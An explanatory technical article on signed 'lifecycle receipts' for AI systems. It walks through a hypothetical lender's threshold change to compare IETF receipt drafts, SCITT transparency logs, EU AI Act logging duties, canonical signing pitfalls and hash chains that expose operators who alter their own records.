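# Lifecycle event receipts for AI systems

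## What a lifecycle receipt is and why ordinary logs may not be enough

A lifecycle receipt is a signed, self-contained record of one change to an AI system or to the way people supervise it. The system's operator might raise a threshold, replace the cryptographic key it uses to sign records, or have an employee review a batch of the system's decisions and record a verdict. Each of these lifecycle events can leave a receipt. The receipt is useful when an auditor, regulator or court later wants to know how the operator had configured the system on a particular day and has no special reason to take the operator's word for it.

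Cryptographers have designed tamper-evident logs since the 1990s, but the formats that apply the idea to AI systems are new. Most are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it, and the IETF asks readers to cite drafts only as work in progress. The main drafts on AI receipts date from 2026, and none is a standard. Individual authors wrote them, some from companies that build receipt software.

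### Why a record of actions needs a record of changes

Most of these drafts concern a different record, the action receipt, which covers one thing the system did or was stopped from doing by other software. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) gives a typical example. An AI agent (a program that uses a model to operate software tools on somebody's behalf) tries to run a tool named delete_database, the policy software in front of the tool refuses, and the receipt records the tool, the verdict "deny", the reason and the time. Farley also defines a separate lifecycle type with eight events, most of them agents, sessions and tasks starting or stopping. The list includes "config_change" but not a new signing key or a human review.

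A hypothetical case shows why the lifecycle type matters. A lender uses an AI system to screen loan applications. The system gives each application a risk score between 0 and 1, refers any that score above 0.70 to a member of staff, and decides the rest itself. On 3 March 2026 the lender raises the threshold to 0.80. On 12 March the system refuses an application that scores 0.74, without human review. In September the applicant complains.

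Suppose the lender can produce a flawless action receipt for 12 March: score 0.74, refused, no referral. That receipt is consistent with a malfunction if the old threshold still applied, and with the system working as the lender had configured it if the new one did. A receipt for 3 March, recording that the threshold went from 0.70 to 0.80 at a stated time and on a stated person's authority, would explain the missing referral. It would also change the applicant's complaint, which would now be about the decision to let the software handle riskier applications alone, and about whoever made that decision.

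The lender could instead write the threshold into every action receipt, and some designs come close to that. Farley's format has an optional field for a digest, or fingerprint, of the policy document in force at the time of the decision. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a research prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, that computes this fingerprint from the same policy text the software evaluates, so a caller cannot cite one policy while the software applies another. This is useful, but a fingerprint identifies a policy without containing it, so an auditor also needs the document. Even a perfect match shows only which rule governed the application on 12 March. It does not show when the rule replaced its predecessor, who approved the change or why, because those facts concern the change on 3 March, which no loan decision records.

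Recording the threshold change as another agent action would not help either, because an employee made the change. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) lists "configuration_change" among an agent's material actions, alongside payments and trades, but that category suits an agent that reconfigures an outside system as part of its work. Software that records only the agent's actions would have no entry for 3 March.

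### Digests, keys and signatures

A digest is a short string that a fixed, public procedure computes from any piece of data. The drafts mostly use SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input gives the same digest on every machine. Changing one character of the input, such as "0.70" to "0.80", produces a digest with no visible relation to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different inputs with the same digest. Someone who kept only the digest of a hundred-page policy document can therefore check, years later, whether the document they are shown is the one the operator had at the time.

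A digest depends on every byte, so a stray space produces a mismatch, and people who exchange digests must first agree on exactly how to write the record. A digest also does not hide an input that is easy to guess, a limit that Beshane states for the prototype. If the lender published only the digest of its threshold setting, an outsider who knew the lender's format could compute the digests of all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

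A digital signature also links a record to its issuer, the organisation that signs it. The issuer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and distributes the public one. To sign a record, its software combines the private key with the record's bytes to produce a signature. In Ed25519, the scheme that Farley makes compulsory for software implementing the format, the signature is 64 bytes long. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the record, and the check succeeds only if the matching private key made that signature over exactly those bytes. The check doesn't require a connection to the issuer or its cooperation, so an auditor can run it on a copy long after the event, even if the issuer has gone out of business.

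A successful signature check shows only that a particular key signed these bytes. It doesn't show that the key belongs to the lender, because a forger can sign a false record with a new key, enclose the public half, and pass the check. Beshane's verifier therefore does not accept a key just because it comes with the signature, and requires the auditor to obtain the key independently. The check also doesn't prove that the date on the receipt is correct, since the issuer filled it in.

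*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), a draft from a company with a product in the field, explains that a receipt establishes that the key's holder issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. It does not establish that the agent was right, that its inputs were true or that anything in the world changed as described. The same limits apply to receipts for lifecycle events. A valid signature on the lender's receipt for 3 March shows that the lender's key signed a statement about a new threshold, but the running system may have kept using 0.70 for another week because nobody restarted it.

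### What the operator's own log leaves open

Nearly every organisation that runs software already logs changes to it, and those logs work well for finding faults. They are less reliable as evidence when the operator is a party to a dispute, because the account of what happened comes from the people whose conduct is in question. Toraman calls this a first-party evidence problem. Farley argues that central logging services require trust in whoever runs the log, because a dishonest or compromised operator can change or omit entries without anyone outside noticing.

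Suppose instead that, in the lender's case, nobody changed the threshold on 3 March, a bug skipped the referral on 12 March, and the lender raised the threshold only in April. When the complaint arrives in September, an administrator with write access inserts a line dated 3 March. The log now looks the same as it would if the lender's account were true. This also hurts an honest lender, which has no better evidence to offer than a dishonest one. Checksums, the short error-detecting codes that many storage formats attach to each entry, do not solve this problem. They can detect errors from a failing disk, but, as Beshane points out, an operator who rewrites an entry can recompute the checksum.

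A signature prevents anyone without the private key from forging a receipt, even if they can write to the log. This may include the database administrator, an intruder and the AI agent itself. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026), whose author is building a log-signing tool called Asqav, recommends keeping the signing key and the stored receipts out of the agent's reach for this reason. But the lender as an organisation holds the key, so in September it can still sign a new receipt and date it 3 March.

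A signed record that only the operator holds is a modest improvement on a log. Most of the benefit comes from an outsider receiving a copy, or some trace of one, at the time. Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt to whoever made the request, and a client who keeps it can later challenge the operator to produce the matching entry. If a lender sent its receipt for 3 March to an outside custodian the same day, it could not replace it undetected in September. An honest lender would then have evidence that a dishonest one could not fabricate.

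Ordinary logs can also lose entries without any dishonesty. Software often responds first and writes the log entry in the background, so a crash between the two destroys the entry. Beshane measured how much slower a system runs when it waits for each record to be stored. On one Apple M4 Pro computer running four threads, the prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds, when it signed each record but let the operating system store it later. When it waited for storage to confirm every record, throughput fell to about 242 requests a second and the median delay rose to 16 milliseconds. That slowdown of more than a hundredfold is serious for a busy stream of decisions and may justify less durable logging there. The same argument doesn't apply to lifecycle events, because a lender that changes a threshold a few times a year can wait 16 milliseconds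 each time.

Ordinary logs still have some value as evidence, even if someone could alter them undetected. Help Net Security puts the value of such logs at zero, which is too strong. A regulator looking into the lender would also have e-mails, change tickets, backups and testimony from the staff involved, and forging all of these consistently is much harder than inserting a line in a database. A well-kept log with restricted access may be enough where little is at stake or nobody is likely to doubt the operator. Signed receipts are for cases where the other evidence is thin, the staff involved have left, or the operator has a motive to falsify the record.

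### Two kinds of receipt

The word "receipt" has two meanings in this literature, and both appear in the same documents. Farley and Toraman use it to mean a statement that the operator signs about its own system, and a lifecycle receipt is a receipt in this sense.

The other meaning comes from the IETF's work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), which began with the problem of tracing where software comes from. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an issuer signs a statement about a product and sends it to a transparency service, which keeps an append-only log. The service checks the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is its signed proof that the log contains the statement. *CBOR Object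 Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the receipt's format, which uses a compact binary container for signed data. Like a shop's receipt, a SCITT receipt comes from the other party to the exchange, whereas an operator-signed receipt is closer to a record the operator keeps for itself.

The IETF published both SCITT documents on its standards track in June 2026, the architecture as RFC 9943 and the receipt format as RFC 9942, but the operator-signed formats for AI agents remain individual drafts. Farley's version 01 was due to expire on 27 October 2026 and Emirdag's version 00 on 15 October. Toraman's version 01 runs until February 2027.

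In SCITT's vocabulary a lifecycle receipt would be a "signed statement", and the two kinds of receipt can work together. Emirdag makes the operator of an AI agent the issuer and gives the log to an "evidence custodian", a separate party with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. Toraman uses "receipt" for the operator's record and specifies how to package it for registration. In the lender's case, the lender signs a statement on 3 March that the threshold is now 0.80 and sends it to the custodian, whose log returns proof of registration. In September the lender can show the statement and the proof, and the applicant's lawyer needs to trust only that the custodian did not help the lender cheat.

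A registered statement can still be false. Birkholz and colleagues concede that transparency cannot prevent a dishonest issuer, but it makes the issuer answerable because the false statement stays on record. A harder question is whether the log could show one history to the lender and another to the applicant. Emirdag reads the SCITT architecture as guaranteeing that it cannot. Toraman holds that a person who has only the receipt, and no connection to the log, does not get that assurance unless somebody also monitors the log and checks that its successive states agree. The architecture favours Toraman's reading. It requires the log to keep a single history and gives outsiders a way to check this, but that protects them only if someone does the checking.

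### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Emirdag lists auditors, regulators, insurers and business counterparties as people who might want such records. The drafts and commentary most often cite Article 12 of the EU AI Act as the legal reason for keeping them. It requires builders of high-risk systems to make them capable of the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". High-risk uses include hiring, law enforcement and credit scoring, where errors can seriously harm people.

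According to *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrotechnical association VDE, the logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also let the provider (the party that develops the system or markets it under its own name) follow its performance after release, and let the deployer (the party that uses it) monitor its operation. Lifecycle events are relevant because they may count as modifications, and of the three kinds, a configuration change has the strongest case. Whether raising one threshold is a *substantial* modification is a legal judgment that depends on the system. On Help Net Security's reading, "automatic" also excludes notes that staff write by hand, which is a reason to have the software that applies a new threshold record the change as it does so.

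The Act does not prescribe signed receipts. According to Help Net Security, Article 12 specifies no format or fields and does not use the word "tamper-proof". According to VDE, the Act does set minimum contents for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the time of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results, but the Act does not require cryptography even there. Claims that a particular receipt design satisfies Article 12 therefore deserve some suspicion. Help Net Security makes such a claim for any scheme with an isolated key and chained signatures, and Emirdag's draft contains a table matching its fields to the Act, but these are opinions. Beshane, whose prototype does much the same work, explicitly makes no claim of legal conformity.

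Article 12 also does not yet apply to the systems it covers. The duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Credit scoring is in Annex III, so the duties for the lender's system begin on 2 December 2027, after the threshold change, the refusal and the complaint. If the lender has receipts from March 2026, it has them because it expected to need them in a dispute, since Article 12 did not yet require them.

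One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. The Act presumes that a system complies with a requirement if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission requested these standards from the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced their first standard for the Act in July. It covers quality management, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal. The other harmonised standards, including those for logging, were still in development in October.

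Two logging standards are in development. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging, had reached the final draft stage by June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The European one, prEN 18229-1, went to national standards bodies for comment in May, and the cover page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) carries a warning that it may not yet be referred to as a European Standard. Smith describes the international text as supplying the technical content and the European text as tying that content to the Act, and the European draft does cite the international one among the documents it depends on.

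According to VDE's summary, an earlier version of the international draft would have systems log during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. It imposes no fixed schema, though an annex offers a sample data structure, and it protects the logs with secure storage, backups and rules on who may read, write or delete them. These are sensible precautions against outsiders and careless staff, but they leave the operator in control of its own evidence. Signed receipts are supposed to narrow that gap. The European draft has one clause on protecting logs and another on events that indicate a potential substantial modification. Under the second, a provider would have to work out whether a change from 0.70 to 0.80 belongs in the log.

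## What a receipt contains and how it is signed

Suppose the lender decides to record its threshold change. The receipt's designer should start from what an auditor will need to know, whether in September or several years later: what changed, on which system, who changed it, who allowed it, why, and when the change took effect. None of the three schemas discussed below has fields for all of these, so the following receipt is an illustration and follows no published format. Its outer shape and several field names come from Farley's draft, "key_thumbprint" comes from a second draft discussed below, and the rest is invented. Its digests and signatures are much shorter than real ones.

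```json
{
  "payload": {
    "type": "example-lender:configuration_change",
    "system_id": "loan-screening-1",
    "changed_by": "staff-0417",
    "approved_by": "staff-0093",
    "setting": "referral_threshold",
    "value_before": "0.70",
    "value_after": "0.80",
    "reason": "Referral backlog above ten working days",
    "effective_at": "2026-03-03T09:00:00Z",
    "issued_at": "2026-03-03T09:00:02Z",
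    "supporting_documents": ["sha256:5d1c...e07a"],
    "previousReceiptHash": "9b42...77f0",
    "issuer_id": "example-lender",
    "key_thumbprint": "sha256:e3a8...40cd"
  },
  "signature": {
    "alg": "EdDSA",
    "kid": "example-lender",
    "sig": "c4e8...1b96"
  }
}
```

The type field identifies the kind of event, and therefore which other fields the receipt should contain. The system identifier matters because the lender may run the same software in several places and raise the threshold in only one. The receipt records the staff numbers of the person who made the change and the person who approved it in separate fields, so the auditor can compare them to see whether a second person agreed to it.

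The new value alone would explain the refusal on 12 March. The old value gives the auditor a cross-check, because it should match the new value in the previous receipt for the same setting. If the two differ, somebody changed the threshold in between without leaving a receipt. The reason field is the weakest because nothing else in the receipt supports it, but an auditor can compare it with e-mails and meeting minutes from the time.

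The receipt gives two times because a change can take effect before or after it is recorded. Here the times are two seconds apart, but an engineer who changes a setting during an emergency at night may not record it until morning, and a change that managers approve today may take effect next month. If the receipt gave only one time, the auditor would have to guess which it was, and could apply the wrong threshold to any application the system decided in between.

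The receipt contains digests of the supporting documents, so the auditor can check that the change ticket the lender produces later is the one it had in March. The previous receipt's digest links the receipts in a sequence, which the next section explains. The last fields identify the issuer and the key, and the signature covers the whole payload.

### What three schemas record

The lifecycle type in version 01 of Farley's draft includes little of this. It is mainly meant to let an auditor work out which AI agent started which others when many run at once, so its optional fields name the agent, its kind, its team and the session that launched it. The required fields are the type, the issuer, the time of issue and one of the eight event values. A valid receipt for the lender's change could therefore contain "config_change", the lender's identifier, a time and a signature. An auditor would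 learn that something changed on 3 March but not what. A lender that wanted to record a key rotation or an oversight review would have to define a new receipt type, which the draft permits. Farley issued version 03 in August 2026, and it expires in March 2027.

*Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) builds on this format, making many of Farley's optional fields compulsory and adding new ones. It is usually called the Asqav profile, after the author's company. It is also an individual Internet-Draft, and version 08 expires in March 2027. Every receipt must carry a digest of the associated data, a digest of the governing policy, the digest of the previous receipt and at least one outside timestamp. The issuer must be a legal entity, not a person, and should preferably be identified by its Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for organisations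 that take part in financial transactions.

The Asqav profile's general lifecycle type mentions key rotations and oversight reviews only as examples in its description and has no dedicated fields for them. Configuration changes have their own subtype. Asqav's own service will not sign one without a digest of the operator's configuration manifest, a list of components and settings described in the section on configuration changes. The subtype for accepting a known risk comes closest to recording a human decision. It requires an approver and a reason, and it has optional fields for the requester and for the time of acceptance, separate from the time of issue. In a stricter compliance mode, the service also rejects receipts in which the requester and approver are the same. Gomes Marques acknowledges that this check compares two pieces of text and does not verify anyone's identity or authority,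 so an employee listed as "staff-0093" in one field and under a user name in the other would pass.

Some of the compulsory fields fit lifecycle events badly because they come from a format for agents' actions. One is a digest of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the permissions it needed and the time. An employee who raises a threshold is not an agent, so the lender would have to fill this field with something artificial. When no software has checked an event against a policy, the receipt gives the verdict "observation" instead of "allow", and its policy digest points to a placeholder document meaning that no policy matched. The verdict is sensible because "allow" would suggest that a check took place, but the placeholder is one more document the lender must keep for years.

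*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) focuses on the organisation and its decisions. It sets out what an organisation should record, and why, at each stage of a language model's lifecycle, from training data and the choice of a base model to adaptation to a task, deployment and monitoring. At deployment, for example, the organisation should record which version went live and where, its prompts and safety filters, who could change it or roll it back, and whether it was in a limited pilot or full use.

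They differ from the two drafts mainly by treating human decisions as events in their own right. An *approval* authorises something, such as a new deployment. A *risk waiver* permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or scope. An *attestation* states that something is true, such as that the evaluation was complete. Each records the person responsible, the reason or statement, the systems it applies to, any conditions, and supporting documents.

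The lender would then have two records for 3 March, an approval from a manager and a configuration change from the deployment software. Separate records can show what a single receipt would not, such as an approval that nobody acted on or a change that went live a day before its approval. Software can also search for changes without an approval, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest a rule requiring an approval before any deployment of a high-risk system. However, the auditor has to match the two records through shared identifiers, and a mistyped identifier can make an authorised change look unauthorised.

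The authors also wrote a small open-source Python library, llm-audit-trail, to show that the design is practical. A developer adds one component to a training script to record the start and end of training, the settings and the evaluation scores. Another component, in the web service that runs the model, records digests of requests and responses. Staff enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line tool that prompts for the owner, the reason and the scope. All records go into one text file, and each contains a digest of its own content combined with the previous record's digest. A checking function recomputes these digests and gives the position of the first mismatch.

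The library showed that one file can hold training, evaluation, approval and serving records in a single sequence, with only a few lines of extra code in common tools. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but publish no measurements. They report no trial in a working organisation, and their two case studies, a bank's mortgage assistant and a hospital's note-writing tool, are hypothetical. The common schema has an optional slot for a signature, but the records they describe in the library carry only digests. Someone with write access could therefore alter an approval, recompute every later digest and leave a file that passes the check, a weakness checksums share.

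| Field | Farley, lifecycle type | Gomes Marques | Ojewale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event type | One of eight values | Open list | Open list |
| Affected system | Agent, optional | Agent, optional | System, model, dataset, deployment |
| Who acted | None | Requester, in risk acceptances | Actor |
| Who authorised it | None | Approver, in risk acceptances | Owner, in decision events |
| State before and after | None | Digest of current configuration, in configuration changes | Free-form details |
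| Reason | None | In risk acceptances | In decision events |
| Time of effect | None | Optional, in risk acceptances | None |
| Time of recording | Required | Required | Included |
| Supporting documents | Digest, optional | Digest, required | References, in decision events |
| Previous receipt | Optional | Required | Included |
| Key used | Identifier | Identifier, with key fingerprint recommended | None |
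| Signature | Required | Required | Optional |

The lender would do best to combine Ojewale and colleagues' schema, which has better content because it records who decided what and why, with the two drafts, which protect the record better. Nothing technical prevents an issuer from putting an approval event inside a signed payload.

### Signing and checking, step by step

JSON, the text format of the receipt above, lets software write the same data in many ways. Names can come in any order, with any number of spaces and line breaks between them. A signature covers exact bytes, so issuer and auditor need one agreed version, the canonical form. Both drafts use RFC 8785, a published specification that sorts the names, removes the spaces between elements and fixes one way of writing each number and special character. For the lender's payload the canonical form is a single long line that begins:

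```
{"approved_by":"staff-0093","changed_by":"staff-0417","effective_at":"2026-03-03T09:00:00Z",
```

In Farley's procedure, the issuer's software builds the payload, converts it to a single canonical line, encodes that line as bytes and signs the bytes with the private key. It writes the signature as 128 hexadecimal characters and attaches it to the payload, which keeps its original, readable layout. The issuer doesn't need to keep the canonical line, because anyone can rebuild it from the payload.

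The auditor's software takes the payload out of the receipt, rebuilds the canonical line, looks up the public key under the identifier in "kid" and checks the signature against the line's bytes. Changing "0.80" to "0.85" alters the line and makes the check fail, but re-indenting the file does not. As in Beshane's prototype, the public key must come from outside the receipt. Farley's list of acceptable sources includes the issuer's authenticated web address and a key that the auditor stored beforehand.

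Both drafts require the key identifier to match the issuer's identifier, so "kid" in the Asqav profile identifies the company, not a specific key. Gomes Marques therefore recommends also recording a digest of the public key, the "key_thumbprint" in the example. If an auditor checks a genuine receipt with the wrong key, the thumbprint mismatch shows that the problem is the key and not the payload. The thumbprint does not prevent forgery, because a forger can sign with a new key and record that key's thumbprint.

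Farley's draft also recommends that verifiers reject unreasonably old receipts, with a default limit of 24 hours, to stop people from passing off old permissions as new ones. This suits software that decides whether to let an agent proceed, but auditors would have to switch the rule off because it would reject almost everything they look at. Gomes Marques forbids rejecting receipts because of their age and instead rejects those dated more than 300 seconds in the future.

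### How honest receipts fail the check

Canonical form works only if everyone produces it identically, and numbers often cause mismatches. Computers usually store fractions as binary approximations called floating-point numbers, and programs differ in how they print them. Suppose the lender later sets its threshold to 1.0 and stores it as a number. RFC 8785 follows JavaScript's rules and writes it as 1, while Python's standard JSON library writes 1.0. If an auditor's Python script sorted the names and stripped the spaces but left the numbers to the library, its line would be two characters longer than the one the lender signed, and the check would fail even though nobody had altered the receipt.

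Gomes Marques names widely used Python, Go and Java libraries whose output differs in documented cases, and bans floating-point numbers from any data that a digest covers. Issuers must write fractions either as text ("0.80") or as a pair of whole numbers (4 and 5). Whole numbers must also stay within about nine quadrillion of zero, because floating-point storage skips some integers beyond that range and a 17-digit account number might come back slightly different. The ban is strict, given that RFC 8785 already specifies how to handle these cases, but following it takes issuers almost no effort. Issuers do need to format the text consistently, because "0.8" and "0.80" are the same threshold but different strings. A lender that mixes them will confuse anyone comparing one receipt's new value with the next receipt's old value.

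RFC 8785 also leaves text unchanged. The é in José can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent. The two look the same but have different bytes, so a database that silently converts one into the other will break the signature.

Disagreement over which bytes the signature covers is more serious, because it can make every receipt from an issuer fail. In the signing steps of Farley's version 01, the key signs the canonical payload, but under a later clarification the signature must cover the SHA-256 digest of the canonical receipt with its signature field removed. If the clarification means the whole receipt, the lender's bytes would begin with the word "payload" instead of "approved_by", and the software would reduce them to a 32-byte digest before signing. An auditor who follows the clarification will reject every receipt from an issuer that follows the signing steps.

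Gomes Marques calls Farley's wording inconsistent and follows the signing steps. A public test collection maintained by Farley's company contains both kinds of receipt. In receipts that use his format, the signature covers only the payload, while in those from another product it covers the whole object except the signature itself. The Asqav profile therefore tells verifiers to determine the rule from the receipt's format before checking the signature, and never to try another rule if the check fails. A verifier that kept trying rules until one matched would leave the auditor unsure which parts of the receipt the signature protected.

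The two drafts also disagree about the digest that links each receipt to the one before. Farley computes it over the whole signed receipt, including the signature, so signing the same payload again produces a different link. Gomes Marques computes it over the payload only, reasoning that the issuer attested to the payload and that the auditor checks each signature separately. Either choice works, but an auditor who applies Farley's rule to an Asqav receipt will wrongly conclude that the sequence is broken. The Asqav profile also writes signatures in base64, a more compact encoding than the hexadecimal Farley requires. Gomes Marques presents the document as a profile of Farley's format, not a rival to it, but software that follows Farley's draft exactly would reject its receipts.

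A format's designer can easily miss such ambiguity, as a test of another format shows. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) describes a protocol for recording individual decisions by AI systems. Emek Can Doğru, an outside programmer, used the text of version 0.1.2 to write software that produces records, and both of the project's own verifiers accepted its output at the first attempt. But Doğru found that the text allowed more than one plausible reading of which bytes to sign and how to write the signature, and records built on the other readings failed.

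Abak had already drawn up version 0.2 of AIREP, which removes the choice. The signed bytes consist of a label with the protocol version and the kind of record, the name of the signature scheme, and the record's digest, each on its own line. The label also prevents anyone from passing off a signature on one kind of record as a signature on another. AIREP verifiers reject any record in which the same field name appears twice, because some programs keep the first value and others the last, so two auditors could read different thresholds in the same receipt.

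A second outsider, Joel Hillier, later wrote a verifier for version 0.2 that matched the expected results in 17 of 18 test cases. Abak attributes the remaining case to an error in the expected results. The match is encouraging, although the expected results came with the tests. No outsider's records have yet been checked with another outsider's verifier for the same version, which is the situation a real auditor would face. A lender choosing a format should ask for published test cases with exact bytes and run a few of its own receipts through a verifier that somebody else wrote.

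### What stays out of the payload

The lender cannot edit a receipt after signing it, and custodians and auditors may keep copies for years, so anything confidential or personal in the payload is very hard to take back. Farley prohibits raw prompts, the inputs that agents pass to their tools, and access keys. Gomes Marques extends the ban to readable network addresses, computer names, hardware identifiers and locations. Personal data belongs in a separate store, with only its digest in the receipt. If a person successfully demands erasure under data protection law, the operator deletes the stored data and keeps the receipt.

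A receipt can still expose confidential information in two places. Farley's format lets an issuer include the first 256 characters of the data as a preview next to its digest, and the Asqav profile keeps this option. The preview contains the whole of any document of 256 characters or fewer, so an issuer that wants confidentiality should leave it out. The reason field is free text, so a manager might enter someone's name, as in "after Mrs Weber's complaint". Staff identifiers need similar care, so the example uses staff numbers, and the lender keeps the list that matches them to names elsewhere.

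Replacing a value with its digest does not hide the value if it is easy to guess, as the lender's threshold is. Suppose the lender moves its system to the data-centre region "eu-central-1" and wants to record the move without telling the custodian where the system runs. The receipt carries the SHA-256 digest of the region's name. The custodian can hash every region name on the cloud providers' public lists, at most a few hundred, until one matches. Even without guessing the name, the custodian can tell when the system moved, because the digest stays the same from one receipt to the next until it changes that day.

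A keyed digest prevents the guessing. The lender generates a long random secret and computes the digest from the secret and the region name, using a standard method, HMAC-SHA-256. The custodian can still list every region but cannot compute the matching digests without the secret. Gomes Marques requires keyed digests for region names, computer names and similar values whenever an issuer includes them.

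With a keyed digest, outsiders can no longer check the value for themselves. A custodian or an applicant's lawyer can confirm that the lender signed this digest on 3 March, but cannot confirm that it stands for "eu-central-1" unless the lender discloses the secret. The Asqav profile gives such receipts a separate verdict, "verified_keyed", so that nobody mistakes them for receipts that a third party can check in full. Ordinary and keyed digests look identical, so the issuer must label the keyed ones. The lender cannot later claim that the digest stood for a different region, because that would take two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. But it can withhold or destroy the secret. Gomes Marques treats destroying the secret as a way to erase data permanently, which helps a lender honour an erasure request but would equally help a lender conceal wrongdoing.

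If the lender uses a single secret for every receipt, the same region always produces the same digest, so the custodian can still see the day of the move. Disclosing the secret to an auditor also lets that auditor guess every other value the lender hid with it. Farley's optional alternative is to mix a fresh random value, called a salt, into each hidden field of each receipt. The lender can then reveal one field by handing over its name, value and salt, and the auditor can recompute the digest without learning anything about the other fields. The lender has to store every salt for as long as it keeps the receipts, because nobody can check a hidden field once its salt is lost. That is a small burden for a few configuration changes a year, and only values like the region need salts. The lender can leave the threshold in plain text if only auditors and the custodian will see the receipt.

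## How order, time and missing records are checked

A valid signature on one receipt does not show whether the lender issued others and later removed them. The drafts address this with the previous receipt's digest, which links an issuer's receipts into a hash chain.

### The hash chain

The example below follows Gomes Marques's payload-only rule, under which the first receipt in a chain carries 64 zeros in place of a previous digest:

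```
H(0) = 0000...0000
H(n) = SHA-256(canonical form of payload n)
payload n contains H(n-1) in the field "previousReceiptHash"
```

By September the lender's chain might contain five receipts:

| No. | Date | Event | Previous digest, as recorded | Digest of this payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 January | System goes live, threshold 0.70 | 0000...0000 | 27c1...e9a4 |
| 2 | 9 February | Staff review a batch of refusals | 27c1...e9a4 | 9b42...77f0 |
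| 3 | 3 March | Threshold rises to 0.80 | 9b42...77f0 | d06e...415b |
| 4 | 14 April | System moves to another region | d06e...415b | 58fa...02cc |
| 5 | 11 May | Staff review another batch | 58fa...02cc | b3d7...9e16 |

The auditor's software computes the digests in the last column, since no receipt contains its own, and compares each one with the digest recorded in the next receipt.

If somebody deletes receipt 3, the other four signatures still pass because those receipts are unchanged. But the link check fails at receipt 4, which records d06e...415b as the digest of its predecessor, while receipt 2, now the one before it, has the digest 9b42...77f0. The auditor doesn't learn what the missing receipt contained. If the lender later produces a "lost" receipt, though, the auditor can test it, because only the original has the digest d06e...415b.

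Altered, swapped and inserted receipts fail the check in the same way. An inserted forgery can carry the correct digest of the receipt before it, but the genuine receipt after it carries that same digest instead of the forgery's. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, tested all four kinds of tampering on a small Python library that chains records of AI-assisted work. There were 500 trials for each kind, and each trial built a new chain, made one random change and ran the check. The check detected the change in all 2,000 trials.

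Chaining also takes little time. Over 10,000 events, the library took 22.42 microseconds to record each one, about 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add it to an unprotected list in memory. Nakrani ran this on a single core of a 2.8 GHz Xeon server processor with Python 3.12 and reported the best of several repeats. The library does not sign its records, and signing would take additional time. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Recording the lender's five receipts above would take about a tenth of a millisecond.

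The digest of the newest receipt, called the chain head, fixes the whole history. If two chains have the same head, their last payloads have the same digest and are therefore identical, unless somebody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. Identical payloads contain the same previous digest, so the argument repeats for each earlier receipt back to the start. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) gives a formal version, in which a forger's chance of success grows at most in proportion to the length of the chain. If one chain is longer, the forger might instead look for a receipt whose digest is 64 zeros. Kao's proof counts this as a collision too, although it is strictly a different problem, which nobody knows how to solve either.

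### Two attacks that leave the chain intact

Suppose that in September the lender would rather blame a software fault than explain a manager's decision. Someone with access to the signing key deletes receipt 3, writes 9b42...77f0 into receipt 4 as the previous digest, and signs receipt 4 again. This changes receipt 4's digest, so they copy the new digest into receipt 5 and sign that again too. All four remaining receipts pass every check. The work takes a fraction of a second and leaves no trace in the chain. Nakrani acknowledges that anyone who controls the storage can recompute the library's whole chain in this way.

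The lender can also drop the newest receipts without the key. In late March, receipt 3 was the last in the chain and no other receipt referred to it, so deleting it broke no link. In September the lender could drop receipts 3, 4 and 5 and hand over only the first two. A history that stops in February might not look odd for a system whose settings change only a few times a year.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured this weakness in *Agent Flight Recorder*. They edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions, including the last two, in a synthetic log of 10,000 events. The hash chain exposed every reordering, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the edit and the deletion of the final event. Nakrani's check detected all 500 deletions, so either none of them removed the last event or the check used something besides the hash links.

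### Anchors and the time between them

Both attacks change the chain head, so an outsider who knows the old head can expose them. An anchor is outside evidence that a receipt or chain head existed by a certain time. Once the lender has anchored the 14 April head, it cannot remove the threshold change without contradicting the anchor.

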